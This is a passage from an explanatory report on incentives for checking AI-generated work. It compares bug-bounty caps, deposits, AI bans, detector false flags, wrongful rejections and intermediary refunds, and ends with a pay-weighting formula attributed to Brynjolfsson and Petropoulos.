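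Apple capped open reports in August, and Ticong (2026), in *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*, reported concerns about delays to credible ones. A cap works like the scarcity of work in the fifty-cent example. Each doubtful report takes a place that a better one could have used, so reporters give up less by checking first. Unlike a deposit, a cap costs poor reporters no money. But people who can open several accounts can evade it, as they did curl's bans, and it slows down the most productive honest researchers.

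| Program | Main hurdle | Cost of an honest mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Code4rena | Deposit and runnable proof | $25 |
| Cantina | Deposit set by each bounty | Nothing, if the platform accepts that it was honest |
| Ethereum | Non-refundable payment | The payment, which valid reporters also lose |
| GitHub | Working proof and reputation | Possibly a lower reputation |
| Apple | Cap on open reports | One place until Apple closes the report |
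| curl | No reward, minor reports public | The reporter's time |

The deposit schemes show that platforms find deposits workable, but no before-and-after figures appear to be public, so it is unclear how much quality improved.

### Bans on AI and false accusations

A ban on AI makes using it riskier but doesn't reward people for checking its output. It also gives people who break the ban a reason to hide it, as some apparently did at curl and in the summarizing experiment on Prolific. Disclosure rules also encourage hiding AI use if people expect to lose work by answering truthfully. GitHub's rule permits AI and holds people responsible for accuracy, so it at least gives them no reason to lie about using it.

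Detectors can help enforce a ban on AI, but they also flag some work written without it. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written items, and a platform closes an account at the first flag. A worker who writes 12 summaries an hour without AI will submit 100 in a little over eight hours, with a 63% chance of at least one false flag. If the platform waited for five flags in 100 items, fewer than 1% of honest workers would lose their accounts, assuming false flags occur at random.

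An AI detector judges wording, so it is likely to flag the same people repeatedly, such as those with a formulaic style or a limited vocabulary in a second language. Waiting for more flags before acting against a worker therefore probably does not protect them. An accused worker can keep drafts or record the screen as evidence, but that takes more unpaid time.

Correctly flagging text as AI-written does not show whether the worker checked it. A worker who corrects two wrong figures in an AI draft leaves nearly all of its wording intact, so the draft is just as likely to be flagged as one the worker never read. Workers then gain more from disguising the text than from checking it. Cantina's penalty for AI-generated reports could have a similar effect. At curl, where all the recent reports involved AI, a literal version of that rule would have penalized mostly accurate reports.

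### Wrongful rejections

Unfair rejections harm workers and also weaken the incentive to check. In the summary example, when a buyer wrongly rejects an item, a careful worker loses the pay for five minutes' work, while a careless one loses it for only one minute's work. An appeal is rarely worth the careful worker's time. At $6 an hour, ten minutes spent appealing are worth $1, twice the 50 cents in dispute.

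Buyers can misjudge validity even when they act in good faith. curl was raising its standard for what counts as a vulnerability when the 45 scanner reports arrived. If it had charged a $25 deposit per report and refunded only confirmed vulnerabilities, the sender would have lost $1,000 on the other 40, although 36 of those identified real bugs. A large AI company could easily afford that loss, but a freelancer in a poor country could not, and might then report only the findings they were most sure of.

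Buyers can reduce this risk by keeping the penalty separate from the pay. For example, a buyer could pay for every item submitted, have a second person review the doubtful ones, and stop hiring people who repeatedly submit bad work. The buyer would pay 50 cents each for some careless summaries, but a careful worker would no longer go unpaid because of one reviewer's mistake. Careless workers could exploit the arrangement if new accounts were easy to open, so it suits buyers who hire the same people repeatedly.

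### Making the intermediary pay

An agency or syndicator usually has more money than the freelancer, so a buyer can collect a larger penalty from it. In the invented newspaper chain, a syndicator that could blame the freelancer lost only $50 from a published error. If it also thought there was an even chance that someone else would catch the error, a $20 check would prevent only $5 in losses on average. If its contract also made it refund the $160 the newspaper had paid, the check would prevent $21 in losses, just enough to be worthwhile. If only half of the published errors were discovered, the refund would have to exceed $350, more than twice the price of the article.

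Deloitte's partial refund to the Australian government shows that buyers can sometimes recover money from a large firm, but a small agency may close instead of paying. An intermediary can also use its own contract to pass the penalty down to the freelancer, who cannot afford it and often has no time to check the output. A buyer who wants the intermediary to do the checking could forbid it from passing the penalty down, and ask who will check each item and how much that person will be paid for it.

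### Errors that surface quickly and errors that stay hidden

Deposits, refunds, reputation scores and rules that make workers redo faulty work suit jobs where faults soon become obvious, such as installing windshields or writing security reports that reviewers can test. When errors stay hidden, as they can in summaries, translations and labels for training AI, these measures penalize the few workers whose errors happen to be found and give the rest little reason to check. Records of checking, test questions with known answers that chatbots get wrong, and hourly pay without a quota suit such work better, but the evidence for them is weaker.

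| Strength of evidence | Rule | What is known | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested by experiment | Request not to use AI, plus a hurdle to copying | Less AI use, checking not measured | Work that must be human |
| Tested by experiment | Bonus for accuracy | Helps on some tasks but not others | Errors the buyer can confirm |
| Supported by practice | Unpaid redo | Quality held up at Safelite | Errors that surface quickly |
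| Supported by practice | No reward for reports | Fewer invented reports at curl, but tools also improved | Errors that surface quickly |
| In use, effect on checking unmeasured | Deposits, rankings, caps, refunds by intermediaries | Platforms and buyers can enforce them | Errors that surface quickly |
| In use, effect on checking unmeasured | Gold questions, hourly pay | Both depend on details such as pass marks and timers | Hidden errors |
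| Argued or simulated only | Separate pay for an audited check, planted errors | No trial with real workers checking AI output | Hidden errors |

Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos offer a formula for choosing between paying for results and paying for work done:

weight on results ÷ weight on inputs = noise in the input measure ÷ noise in the results measure,

where noise means variance. If complaints from readers are nine times as noisy a guide to a worker's care as audited records of checking, pay should depend nine times as heavily on the records. If both are very noisy, Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos recommend mostly fixed pay, because variable pay would then expose people to risk without telling the buyer much about their effort.

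Paying for results can be unfair even when the results are measured well. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos distinguish measuring an outcome from attributing it to someone. A publisher might learn exactly how many customers misunderstood a translated manual and still not know whether the translator, the original writer or the page layout caused the confusion. Charging the translator for every confused customer would be unfair and a poor way to get a careful check.
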